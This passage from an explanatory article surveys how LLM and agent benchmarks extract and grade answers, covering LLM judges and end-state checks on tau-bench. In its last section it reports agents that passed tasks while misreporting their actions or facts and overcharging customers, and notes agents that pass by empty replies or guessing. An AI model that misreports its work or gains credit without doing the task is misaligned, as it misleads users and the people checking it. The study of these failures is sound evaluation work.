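Marking every unreadable response wrong also causes errors. In 17% of the 110 cases, the model gave the right answer in words, such as "No.", and would lose the point for not writing a letter. If that share holds for the whole benchmark, this rule understates the two models' scores by 5 or 6 points, while the nearest-option rule overstates them by about 16. These figures are rough because they apply one pooled rate to both models, but by this estimate, marking unreadable responses wrong distorts MMAD scores less than the nearest-option rule does.

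### Why no rule is safe everywhere

On PMC-VQA, a set of medical questions about images, the nearest-option rule lowered Llama's score by 19 points. The grader compares the spelling of every response with the options, even when it has already read a letter from the response, and the spelling match can override that letter. On 153 of 600 questions, Llama gave the correct letter and the grader replaced it with a different option.

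Hasan and Lwowski measured the effects of the fallback and the overrides separately. The fallback added 2.0 points to Llama's score, and the overrides removed 21.0. Pixtral gained 9.7 points from the fallback and lost 2.2 to the overrides, so the same code lowered Llama's score and raised Pixtral's. In a smaller sample of 48 responses from each model, labelled mostly by the LLM judge, the grader wrongly denied credit to 15 of Llama's responses and wrongly gave credit to 4. For Pixtral, the counts were 2 and 5.

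Marking unparsed responses wrong can distort a score even more when the extractor is poor. *Learning to Look* (2026) tested a vision model on MMMU with VLMEvalKit, a widely used evaluation program that marks a multiple-choice response wrong if it can't extract an answer and has no LLM judge. The model scored 8.9%, well below the score expected from guessing among four options, because the program couldn't parse most of its step-by-step responses. The researchers then re-scored the saved responses with better extraction rules, which looked in order for an explicit answer phrase, a bold letter, an option in the last line, and the text of a single option near the end. The score rose to 55.1%, with any responses that still couldn't be parsed marked wrong.

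Scoring by option probabilities isn't reliably better. On OmniMedVQA, it gave Llama 40.3%, while the nearest-option rule gave 56.5%.

MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with images, has the highest non-compliance rate of the eight benchmarks that Hasan and Lwowski examined. Its extractor found no answer in 54% to 69% of responses, depending on the model. MathVision marks such responses wrong, so its fallback gave no false credit. Its scores could be too low, though, if the extractor missed correct answers in those responses, and nobody checked how often that happened.

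A non-compliance rate doesn't determine how much false credit a score contains. Pixtral gained 21 points on MMAD with a rate of 29%, about 10 points on PMC-VQA with a rate of 61%, and nothing on MathVision with a rate of 69%.

Hasan and Lwowski tested only small open models, and larger ones usually follow format instructions better, so the fallback should matter less for them. Even among the five small models, they found no robust change in ranking from the fallback alone. A different model took first place on MMMU when they marked unreadable responses wrong, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.58). On MMAD, Pixtral and Llama gained almost the same amount, so Llama stayed ahead under both rules. Changing the extractor did reorder the models on ScienceQA.

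### Dropping unreadable responses from the count

When a grader leaves unreadable responses out of the total, a model with c correct answers and v readable responses on n questions scores c/v instead of c/n.

One CTI-Bench task gives a model the description of a software flaw and asks for the code of the underlying weakness. Berriche and colleagues found that Gemma-4 gave a readable code on only 2 of 1,000 questions. Most of its other responses contained text but no code, and one repeated the number 262594. The released scoring method counts only readable answers. Both of Gemma-4's were correct, so it scored 100.0%, the highest of the ten models, whereas counting all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%.

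Neither figure is a good estimate of what Gemma-4 can do. It scored 70.9% on the same task in the researchers' common pipeline, which changed the prompt and generation settings as well as the extraction. Counting every question prevents a model from raising its score by leaving questions unanswered, but it can't recover answers that the model never wrote.

Primus-Nemotron, a security model, scored 100.0% on a task from SECURE when Berriche and colleagues counted only readable responses, and 9.4% when they counted all responses. Foundation-Sec's score on the CTI-Bench weakness task changed much less, from 69.1% to 63.6%. Counting only readable responses inflates scores more for models that fail to answer more often, so it can change a ranking even when the models are similarly accurate on the questions they answer.

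AthenaBench also drops unreadable responses from its task on rating the severity of software flaws. When Berriche and colleagues restored them, nine of the ten models' scores fell, by up to 85.4 points. Part of that drop comes from the penalty they chose, which was the maximum error of 10 for each unreadable response. AthenaBench converts the average error into a percentage that reaches zero at an average error of 7.7, so a model with 77% of its responses unreadable would score zero even if it got all the others exactly right.

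Dropping unreadable responses has little effect when there are few of them. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) left out the 1.3% of responses that its extractor couldn't read, which can't have raised overall accuracy by more than 1.3 points. The paper justifies the exclusion by attributing these failures to the models, which gave contradictory answers, buried the answer in thousands of tokens or repeated characters endlessly. But failures caused by the models are a better reason to mark the responses wrong than to leave them out.

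Accuracy on readable responses can still be useful if readers also know how many responses were readable. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) excludes invalid responses but reports the share of valid ones alongside its results. It warns that a high score on the valid responses doesn't show that a model reliably gives an answer.

### When the judge fails

An LLM judge can also fail to return a verdict, for example because its request times out. The scorer then has no grade to record, even though the model under test may have answered correctly.

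*ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically creates test tasks for agents, with simulated email, calendars and other services. An LLM judge grades part of each task on a scale from 0 to 1. If the call to the judge fails or takes longer than 30 seconds, the grader awards what the paper calls a "neutral" 0.5.

The judge accounts for up to 55% of the completion score, or 65% in tasks that involve files, and completion makes up 80% of the total. A failed call, scored as 0.5, can therefore add 0.5 × 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.22, or 22 points out of 100, to the total of an agent that deserved a zero from the judge, and take 22 points from one that deserved full marks. Failed calls thus narrow the gap between the scores of strong and weak agents.

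The other 20% of the total is for robustness, the share of simulated service errors from which the agent recovers. If a run contains no errors, the agent gets full marks for robustness. Every model and agent program in the published results scored 100.0% on robustness, and it's impossible to tell from that figure alone how much of the credit came from recovering from errors and how much came from runs that had none.

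Other graders handle a failed judge differently. *R^3-Bench* (2026), in which a model divides one budget among six problems, gives no credit but records the failure, so readers can tell it apart from a wrong answer. Berriche and colleagues planned to drop the affected question from the count, though their judge never failed. Dropping a question for this reason is easier to defend than dropping a model's unreadable responses, because a broken connection usually has nothing to do with the quality of the answer.

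A default mark can do more harm when software uses the scores to choose between versions of a system. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes an LLM judge that rated qualities of computer code from 1 to 5. A second model repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions, and the software kept whichever version produced ratings closest to a reference set. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then wrote unstructured prose without ratings, and the grading code silently recorded a 3 for every quality.

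The reference ratings were closer to a constant 3 than to the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the software selected the broken instructions as the best version, and only a human check caught the mistake. Wahi also reports the opposite failure. An agent returned correct classifications as a list, as its new instructions required, but the scoring code was written for a different structure and crashed. Depending on how the surrounding software handled the crash, the run either stopped or recorded a pass rate of 0%.

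## Deciding whether an answer matches the reference

A correctly extracted answer may still be written differently from the reference. For example, a model may write "0.20" when the reference is "0.2", or "FancyBear" when the reference is the hacking group "Fancy Bear". A person would accept both answers, but software accepts them only if its matching rule allows for the difference.

### From exact strings to language models

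The rules in the table run roughly from the strictest to the most lenient. APT28 is another name for Fancy Bear.

| Matcher | "0.20" for "0.2" | "FancyBear" for "Fancy Bear" | "APT28" for "Fancy Bear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Normalised string (lower case, no spaces or punctuation) | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Numeric tolerance | Accepts | Can't compare | Can't compare |
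| Symbolic equality | Accepts | Can't compare | Can't compare |
| List of accepted aliases | Rejects | Accepts if listed | Accepts if listed |
| Partial credit for shared words | No credit | No credit | No credit |
| LLM judge with the reference | Very probably accepts | Very probably accepts | Probably accepts |

An exact matcher compares an answer with the reference character by character. *Grading the Grader* (Zheng and Hsu, 2026) points out that DSGym, a test suite for data-analysis agents, does this by default and so rejects "0.20". Spacing can also cause a mismatch, as in an example from *TinyV* (2025) where a checker rejects "f(x)=2x" because the reference is "f(x) = 2 x".

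A normalising matcher simplifies both strings before comparing them, usually by changing capitals to lower case and deleting spaces and punctuation. It then matches "FancyBear" with "Fancy Bear", but not "0.20" with "0.2", because these become "020" and "02". It can also mark a wrong answer correct, since "1.5" and "15" both become "15".

A numeric matcher reads the strings as numbers. A common rule accepts an answer x for a reference r if

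|x − r| ≤ max(rtol × |r|, atol)

Here rtol is the relative tolerance, a fraction of the reference, and atol is the absolute tolerance, a fixed amount. Zheng and Hsu set rtol to 0.02 and atol to 0.000001, so a reference of 0.61 allows answers from about 0.598 to 0.622. The absolute tolerance matters when the reference is zero, because 2% of zero is zero. Relative tolerance doesn't suit some numbers, such as years. If the reference is 2019, 2% is about 40 years, so the rule would accept 1980. CORE-Bench's prediction intervals are a variant whose width comes from repeated runs.

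Mathematical answers can be equal without looking alike, so some matchers use algebra software. According to its documentation, reproduced in the directory Ecosyste.ms, Hugging Face's free tool Math-Verify first compares the tidied strings, then the structure of the expressions (a + b equals b + a), then their numerical values. Finally, it tests whether one expression minus the other simplifies to zero, so it accepts x² + 2x + 1 for (x + 1)². *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that Hugging Face used the tool to re-evaluate all 3,751 models ever submitted to its leaderboard because the earlier grading of mathematics was unreliable.

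Symbolic matchers fail on notation they can't parse. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) lists math problems that have several answers as a weak point of Math-Verify. It also warns that parsing a reference answer directly can alter the expression, which can make a correct key wrong. Skywork's developers avoid this by putting the reference answer inside `\boxed{}` before parsing it.

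Rule-based checkers reject many more correct answers outside mathematics. *General-Reasoner* (2025) tested two checkers on 50,000 answers from many subjects that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. A rule-based checker built on Math-Verify accepted only 22.2% of them, while a language model trained to compare answers accepted 78.7%. Any mistakes in Gemini's verdicts are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The rule-based checker did worst on lists and plain text, which algebra software isn't designed to compare.

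### Two names for one attacker

CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both ask a model to read a report of a cyberattack and name the group responsible. CTI-Bench has a strict scoring rule, which accepts only the name in the answer key, and a lenient one, which also accepts aliases and related groups. For one question, the key lists SideCopy and Llama-3.3 answered Transparent Tribe, a different group that CTI-Bench lists as related. Only the lenient rule marks this answer correct.

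Berriche and colleagues applied both rules to the same responses to CTI-Bench's 50 questions. The table also includes scores from AthenaBench, which has different questions and strict right-or-wrong grading.

| Model | CTI-Bench, strict | CTI-Bench, lenient | AthenaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 94% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 86% | 33% |
| Llama-3.3 | 44% | 70% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS | 42% | 64% | 5% |
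| Qwen3.6 | 32% | 62% | 14% |
| Gemma-4 | 20% | 26% | 7% |
| Primus-Nemotron | 16% | 32% | 12% |

The largest gap is Llama's 70 points between the lenient CTI-Bench score and the AthenaBench score. The scoring rules can't account for all of it, though Berriche and colleagues attribute gaps like this to them. Changing the rule on the same CTI-Bench responses moves Llama's score by 26 points. The other 44 points separate two strict scores on different questions, so harder questions or different prompts may explain much of that difference.

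The clean comparison is within CTI-Bench, where the lenient rule raises scores by as much as 30 points (for Qwen3.6). It also changes the order of some models. Gemma-4 leads Primus-Nemotron by 4 points under the strict rule but trails it by 6 under the lenient one, although with 50 questions those gaps are two and three answers.

Graders need to treat aliases and related groups differently. "APT28" and "Fancy Bear" are names for the same group, so rejecting one when the key has the other marks a correct answer wrong. An alias list fixes this. Transparent Tribe is a wrong answer that names a related group, but CTI-Bench's lenient rule gives it full marks. Berriche and colleagues accepted aliases but not related groups in their common pipeline.

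### Partial credit and harmless rewording

Some matchers give a close answer part of a mark. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, had 21 models read encyclopedia passages, scanned documents and meeting transcripts, all supplied as text, and fill in the fields of a JSON record. The main score is the share of fields that match the reference exactly. A second score gives partial credit for shared words, after removing capitals, punctuation and articles:

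credit = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the reference + words in the answer)

Exact matching rejects reworded correct answers as well as wrong ones. Singh and colleagues sort some of the rejected values into these two groups. The table applies their formula to three of those values and to a fourth from their scoring instructions.

| Reference | Model's value | Kind of difference | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
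| 15 to 35 years | 25 to 35 | Real error | 0.57 |
| ISITEK Project | ISITEK | Real error, according to the researchers | 0.67 |
| December 1st | First of December | Harmless rewording | 0.40 |
| American | United States | Plausible rewording | 0 |

The wrong age range scores higher than the correct date because the formula counts words regardless of meaning. The verdict on "ISITEK" is also debatable, since many readers would accept the shorter name.

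The best exact-match scores were 83.0% on encyclopedia text, 67.2% on documents and 23.7% on meetings. Singh and colleagues give examples of harmless rewording but don't count them, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from wrong answers. With partial credit, the score of the leading model on meetings, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rises to 46.4%, but some of that credit goes to wrong values. Exact-match and partial-credit scores also both fall when a response breaks the required structure, because every field in it then gets zero.

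The choice of matcher affects the ranking too. On encyclopedia text, GPT-5 comes thirteenth by exact match and fourth by shared words. (The researchers' own model, Interfaze-Beta, is among the 21.)

### One data-analysis agent, three graders

A matcher can work only with the answer it receives, and Zheng and Hsu's study shows how much this matters. They tested LAMBDA, a data-analysis system in which one agent writes and runs code and another handles errors, on 153 questions about data files. Each question had a single number as its reference answer. An annotator read every full transcript and found that 72 of LAMBDA's answers agreed with the reference and 81 did not.

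| Grader | Correct answers recognised, out of 72 | False credit, out of 81 | LAMBDA's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, with last-number extractor | 19 (26%) | 0 | 12.4% |
| Strict, with keyword extractor | 62 (86%) | 0 | 40.5% |
| Lenient | 70 (97%) | 0 | 45.8% |
| Human annotator | 72 | – | 47.1% |

The two strict graders use the same 2% tolerance and differ only in how they extract the answer. The first takes the last number in the output, which is often a list item's number or a setting such as a significance level. The second, a keyword extractor, divides the output into blocks and picks the one that shares the most words with the question, with a bonus for phrases such as "the answer is". If one to three numbers remain in that block, the matcher takes the one closest to the reference. This gives LAMBDA up to three chances to match, so a stray number could earn it false credit, though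 none did here.

The lenient grader uses GPT-4o-mini to re-examine every answer that the strict grader rejects. GPT-4o-mini reads LAMBDA's full output, picks out the number presented as the final answer, and accepts it if it is within 3% of the reference. In one task, LAMBDA had to find the probability that a borrower owned a home or had a mortgage. It correctly printed 0.61, but the strict grader's keyword extractor selected a block of code and took the 2 from an instruction to round to two decimal places. GPT-4o-mini found the 0.61. On another run of the same question, the strict grader also found it.

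These results rely on a follow-up prompt. LAMBDA is built for conversation and tends to end a turn with suggestions for further analysis, so its first output often has no single final answer. If the extractor found no number or more than three, the software asked LAMBDA to reply with only one number, up to twice per task. This raised the share of gradable runs from 36% (55 of 153) to 97% (149), and the share that passed the lenient grader from 16% to 46%. Repeating the original question in the follow-up prompt made no clear difference.

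The follow-up prompt sometimes gave an agent another turn to do the work, as well as a chance to reformat its answer. In 78 of the 94 runs the prompt rescued, GPT-4o-mini could find no final answer in the earlier output, and in some cases there was none. In a task about fitting a Poisson distribution, for example, LAMBDA first displayed the data and asked which column to use. Scores with and without the prompt therefore measure somewhat different things.

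The zero false credits are encouraging, but 81 wrong answers are too few to rule out a false-credit rate of about 3%. The only annotator saw the automated grades during a first pass over short excerpts and used the same 3% tolerance as the lenient grader, both of which could have raised the agreement. The study also covers only one system and only questions whose answer is a single number. Even on these questions, an answer that doesn't match the key can reflect a defensible choice. In one task, LAMBDA reported a one-sided p-value of 0.006, while the key had the two-sided value, 0.012.

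### Separating extraction losses from matching losses

Zheng and Hsu's strict grader missed answers mostly because it failed to extract them. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured extraction and matching losses separately. They ran 36 open models on 15 benchmarks, asking them to end every response with "Final answer:" and the answer. They then used fixed patterns to extract the answers and conventional matchers to grade them. They compared the results with verdicts from a large language model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, which agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of 3,212 sampled labels.

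| Model and type of question | Points lost | Lost at extraction | Lost at matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B, mathematics | 30.4 | 29.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen-3 32B, mathematics | 10.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Qwen-3 32B, multiple choice | 23.8 | 0.5 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-3 4B, reading comprehension | 30.8 | 0.0 | 30.8 |

Answer extraction failed on over 60% of Llama-3 70B's mathematics responses and about 20% of Qwen-3 32B's. Qwen lost only 2.6 points this way, presumably because most of its affected responses were wrong or unfinished. Gemma followed the format almost perfectly on reading comprehension and still lost 30.8 points, often because it added extra words to a correct answer and the matcher measured word overlap. The losses also changed rankings, with Qwen-3 32B falling an average of 18 places among the 36 models on multiple-choice questions.

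Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' remedy is BERT-as-a-Judge, a small model that only grades responses. Given the question, the response and the reference, it outputs the probability that the response is correct. It has 210 million parameters and takes about a fifth of a second per response on a laptop processor. They trained it on about a million examples labelled by Nemotron.

| Type of question | Patterns and conventional matchers | Patterns first, BERT-as-a-Judge if extraction fails | BERT-as-a-Judge alone |
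|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 90.5% | 97.7% |
| Reading comprehension | 73.0% | 75.2% | 89.2% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 89.9% | 93.9% |

The figures are the share of verdicts that agree with Nemotron's. Calling the small model only when extraction fails corrects few errors, because most occur after the extractor has found an answer. An evaluator who monitors only the non-compliance rate would miss these errors.

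BERT-as-a-Judge matched or beat general-purpose judges up to 70 times its size on most of the benchmarks. The comparison somewhat favours it because it was both trained and tested on Nemotron's labels, but its advantage over fixed patterns is too large for this to explain.

### Answer matching against multiple choice

Evaluators often choose multiple-choice questions to avoid having to decide whether a written answer matches the reference. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that this is no longer necessary. They propose that the model answer the question without seeing the options, and that a second language model compare its answer with the reference.

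The paper's first argument is that multiple-choice options contain clues to the answer. A small model, Qwen3-4B, trained to pick the right option without seeing the question, reached 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, which has two options per question, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would give 10%. A model that sees the question may not use these clues.

They then compared several grading methods on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions whose free-form answers software can check reliably. They used Scott's π, a statistic similar to Cohen's kappa, to measure agreement.

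| Method | Agreement with the true grade (π) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 compares the answer with the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters, compares the answer with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges the answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |

A 1.7-billion-parameter model that is given the reference answer grades better than a 671-billion-parameter model that isn't, because comparing two answers is usually easier than working out whether one of them is true. Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade, but the figure for them is low because picking an option is easier than producing an answer, so the two formats often give different results on the same question.

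The pattern held on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where people graded the responses. Without the options, scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 points and several models changed rank. Matching cost no more in total than multiple choice, because models write longer responses when given options.

Answer matching doesn't suit the many multiple-choice questions that make sense only with their options or have several correct answers. Removing these questions cut the datasets by more than half. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

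### The case against LLM judges

One objection to LLM judges is that they accept wrong answers that sound plausible. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges and found that 60–65% of the errors made by the three best were wrong answers marked correct. When Chandak and colleagues used frontier models as judges without a reference answer, over 80% of the errors were of this kind.

Judges that have the reference tend to err in the other direction, by rejecting correct answers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an LLM judge with human raters on answers to legal questions. The judge wrongly accepted 0.9% of all answers and wrongly rejected 10.8%, often because the answer was right but less specific than the reference. It therefore rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted and accepted about 3% of those that people rejected. Measured accuracy would be 62.1% with the judge's grades,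 compared with 72.0% with the human grades.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found almost the same proportions in 624 answers to open questions, with 5 cases of false credit and 66 of missed credit. Most of the missed credit came from references that left out acceptable answers. Judges that also had retrieved facts were much more likely to recognise such answers. So a match with the reference is strong evidence that a response is right, but a mismatch is weaker evidence that it is wrong.

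Some judges are more accurate. In *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026), a human reviewer agreed with all 50 sampled decisions the judge made on questions about the EU's AI Act. With a sample of that size, the judge's error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

Another objection is that a judge's scoring can change between versions. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 in a system that scores proposals and selects the top 30%. The new version changed 59% of the selection and gave 93% of the proposals the same score. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested five version changes in essay marking, and each made the judge harsher or more generous, with no consistent direction. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found no robust improvement between successive releases of the MiniMax model, and found that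 combining repeated verdicts helps little when their errors are correlated.

Proposals and essays have no single right answer, so those two results probably overstate how much a judge drifts when it only compares an answer with a reference. Chandak and colleagues found that model rankings stayed highly stable across three matchers. Small open-weight models now match answers well, so an evaluator can also prevent version changes by running a fixed copy of one.

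LLM judges also depend on a correct key, and they don't always follow the one they're given. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct references with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade by the reference provided. For each question, the judge saw one response that agreed with the wrong reference and one that agreed with the correct one. The table shows how often the verdict followed the reference provided on SciQ, a set of science questions.

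| Judge | Original reference | Random wrong reference of the same type |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judges mostly failed by rejecting responses that matched the wrong reference. When the wrong reference agreed with what the judge already believed, the problem nearly disappeared, so the judges were relying on their own knowledge. Better instructions and worked examples didn't solve the problem. Randomly substituted references are often absurd, while real mistakes in an answer key are usually more believable. When the wrong references were plausible, GPT-4o followed them 77.1% of the time.

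A judge that ignores a wrong answer key can still score answers incorrectly. On the packet question in RedSage-Bench, the key lists 60 bytes but the correct answer is 52. A judge like GPT-4o might reject "60 bytes" as false and also reject "52 bytes" because it doesn't match the key. GPT-5 would be more likely to follow the key and mark "60 bytes" correct, which makes its verdicts more predictable but also repeats more of the key's mistakes.

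## How agents' tool calls and end results are graded

When an agent issues a refund, the result is a change in the company's records and whatever the agent told the customer. A grader can check the command the agent sent, the records afterwards, or the conversation. Any of these checks can miss errors or reject correct work.

### One refund, seven checks

Suppose a customer named Ana has an insured trip that cost $420. She falls ill and asks an airline's agent for her money back. The airline's policy allows a refund if an insured customer is ill, but the agent must state the amount and get a clear "yes" before it changes anything. Ana agrees, and the agent sends this tool call, a structured command to the airline's software:

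```
cancel_and_refund(reservation_id="K7Q2ZD", amount=420.00, reason="illness")
```

The software cancels the booking and refunds Ana's card, and the agent tells her that $420 will arrive within a week. The table lists seven checks that a grader could run, with invented examples of how each can go wrong.

| Check | Could wrongly accept | Could wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|
| Is the call well formed? | A readable call that refunds $4,200 | The right call with a sentence in front of it |
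| Does it fit the tool's schema (its list of arguments and their types)? | $4,200, which is a valid number | "420.00" in quotation marks, even if the tool would convert it |
| Do the arguments match the reference call? | The right call, sent before Ana agreed | "medical" as the reason, when the key has "illness" |
| Is the end state right? | A refund issued without checking the insurance | A permitted alternative that Ana preferred, such as a later flight |
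| Did anything else change? | A look at another customer's file, which alters no data | A harmless note on Ana's account |
| Did the agent follow the rules? | A missing confirmation that the judge overlooks | A polite remark that the judge counts as a violation |
| Did the agent tell Ana the truth? | "$420 will arrive tomorrow", if the grader only searches for "420" | "Four hundred and twenty dollars", under the same search |

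Ordinary software can run the first five checks and give the same result every time. The last two usually need a person or an LLM judge because they depend on the meaning of a conversation.

### Reading the call

Some older benchmarks have models write commands as ordinary text in a set layout, and a parser has to find the command, much as an extractor has to find an answer. The database tasks in AgentBench, an early suite of agent tests, work this way. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models a structured interface for tool calls instead and kept the original scoring rule. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score rose from 36.7% to 63.3%, and judging by the logs, most of the gain probably came from fewer parsing failures.

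The same researchers also ran the retail tasks of tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, in their common set-up. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score rose from 20.0% to 55.7%, while GPT-4o's fell from 61.2% to 28.7%, reversing their order. That set-up also changed the prompts and the software that runs the agent, so formatting alone may not explain the reversal.

A schema check catches a missing reservation number, or text where a number belongs, but it misses an amount of $4,200 that should be $420. In *PluginEval*, Xu, Julius and colleagues (2026) built the answer key for a Chinese-language benchmark of tool use. Language models proposed reference calls, and the researchers' software checked each call against the schema, ran it and had other language models judge its content. Without the content check, the false-positive rate rose from 0% to 78%, because many calls ran without an error but returned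 something irrelevant.

### Comparing the call with a reference call

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) compares the structure of a tool call with a stored answer. Its code parses the call into a syntax tree, which separates the function's name from the names and values of its arguments. It then checks that the function's name matches, every required argument is present, no argument falls outside the schema, and each value has the right type and is on a list of accepted values.

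The spacing of the refund call and the order of its named arguments therefore make no difference. A call that gives the reason as "medical" passes only if the answer key lists that word alongside "illness".

BFCL's code removes characters such as hyphens and slashes from text values before it compares them, so "2026-06-20" matches "2026/06/20". But 1/12/2026 and 11/2/2026 both become 1122026, so if a tool takes dates as text, an agent could enter the wrong month and still pass. For longer tasks, BFCL also runs the calls in simulated software and compares the resulting states.

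PluginEval uses an LLM judge to allow for differences in wording. It has 2,500 requests that need a tool and 500 that look as if they do but don't, all checked by people. The judge, GPT-5.2, receives the request, the model's calls and the reference calls. It first matches the tools by exact name. For each matched tool, it decides whether the arguments mean the same as the reference arguments, and its instructions forbid it to add requirements of its own. It can accept "medical" for "illness", but it has to treat dates strictly, so a range of days doesn't match a single day. If a request needs several calls, a model that gets one argument wrong gets no credit for that request.

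Three reviewers checked 300 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 94% to 97% of them. They confirmed every verdict that a model had missed a required tool or called one it didn't need. But they confirmed only 88% to 93% of the verdicts that an argument was wrong, so some models probably lost credit for acceptable wording. The reviewers also disputed 1% to 5% of the calls the judge had accepted.

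Models can also have very different faults that a single success rate doesn't show. GPT-5.4 made the fewest argument errors of the five models Xu and colleagues tested, but had the lowest success rate on requests that needed a tool (49.2%). It missed a required tool in 34% of those requests and called an unnecessary tool in 33% of the requests that didn't need one.

A match with the reference call doesn't show that the agent acted at the right time. The call would have been identical if the agent had refunded Ana before she agreed.

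### Comparing the end state

In tau-bench, from the AI company Sierra, a language model plays the customer. The agent has a written policy and tools that read and change a database. The grader replays a reference list of actions on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the database as the agent left it. If the customer needed a particular piece of information, the grader also searches the agent's messages for it. The agent earns credit only if it passes both checks.

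Grading by comparing databases lets an agent look up bookings in any order and ask as many questions as it needs. The comparison covers the whole database, so an agent that also issued a refund to an unrelated customer would lose the point.

Some tau-bench customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct end state is then the same as the starting state. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, compared with 35% of the airline tasks for an agent based on GPT-4o.

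The same paper introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which distinguishes two conditions for a sound benchmark. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task only if it has the skill the task measures, and outcome validity means that an agent passes only if it succeeded at the task. Zhu, Jin and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found task validity problems in seven and outcome validity problems in seven.

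The checklist has three requirements for comparing end states. The key should include every state that a successful agent could reach, which for Ana might include a later flight. The grader should also check data that the task gives the agent no reason to touch. Finally, the correct state should be complex enough that an agent can't reach it with a trivial change. Tau-bench's forbidden requests don't meet the third requirement, because the correct state requires no change.

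An agent can also reach the right state by guessing. Some tasks in *MultiVerse*, a Google DeepMind benchmark with 35 simulated online services, leave out a detail that only the user knows. Agents passed 248 of 18,000 attempts at such tasks without ever getting a reply from the user (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026). Usually a default choice happened to match the answer key, or data in the services hinted at the answer.

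### Successes that break the rules

Even an agent that finds the correct end state by its own work may break rules or misinform the customer along the way. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measured how often this happens. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on tau-bench four times per task, and GPT-5 judged every conversation against the policy and the task's reference information. A run kept its credit only if it passed six further checks:

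U′ = U × I_pc × I_pf × I_ec × I_df × I_intent × I_qf

U is tau-bench's own mark, and U′ is the mark after the extra checks. Every term is either 1 or 0:

- I_pc is 1 if the agent's actions complied with the policy.
- I_pf is 1 if the agent described the policy correctly.
- I_ec is 1 if the agent's claims about its actions matched what it did.
- I_df is 1 if the agent reported data such as prices and dates correctly.
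- I_intent is 1 if the agent respected the customer's stated wishes.
- I_qf is 1 if the agent answered the customer's direct questions or explained why it couldn't.

The terms are multiplied, so the agent gets no credit if any of them is 0. If the agent refunded Ana correctly but told her that the insurance would also cover a missed meeting, I_pf would be 0 and so would U′.

Between 27% and 78% of the successes, depending on the model and domain, failed at least one of the six checks. The last two columns of the table show the share of tasks that a model passed in all four trials, a measure of reliability.

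| Model and domain | Success rate | After the six checks | Passed all four trials | After the six checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi, retail | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral, retail | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 44% | 18% |
| Kimi, airline | 48% | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| Mistral, airline | 40% | 9% | 18% | 2% |

The checks also changed a ranking. In retail, Mistral led Kimi by 7 points under tau-bench's own grading but trailed it by 11 afterwards.

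Some of these faults would matter a great deal to a real customer, yet tau-bench gave full marks to all three of the runs described here. In one airline run, the customer agreed to pay $69 and Mistral charged $209. In another, Kimi told a customer that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m. In the third, GPT-5 found that a customer who claimed to be a Gold member had a regular membership, then transferred her to a human agent with a note that called her a Gold member.

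An LLM judge, which was also one of the three models under test, decided most of these violations. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes it flagged and confirmed violations in 124 (95%). They didn't report a similar review of the successes it cleared, so the number of violations it missed is unknown. Some of the confirmed cases weren't the agent's fault, because the simulated customer ended the conversation before the agent could carry out an approved action.

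The formula also penalizes a small misstatement as heavily as an unauthorized charge. Small error rates add up across the six checks. If each check wrongly failed 2% of clean runs, independently of the others, about 11% of clean runs would lose their credit.

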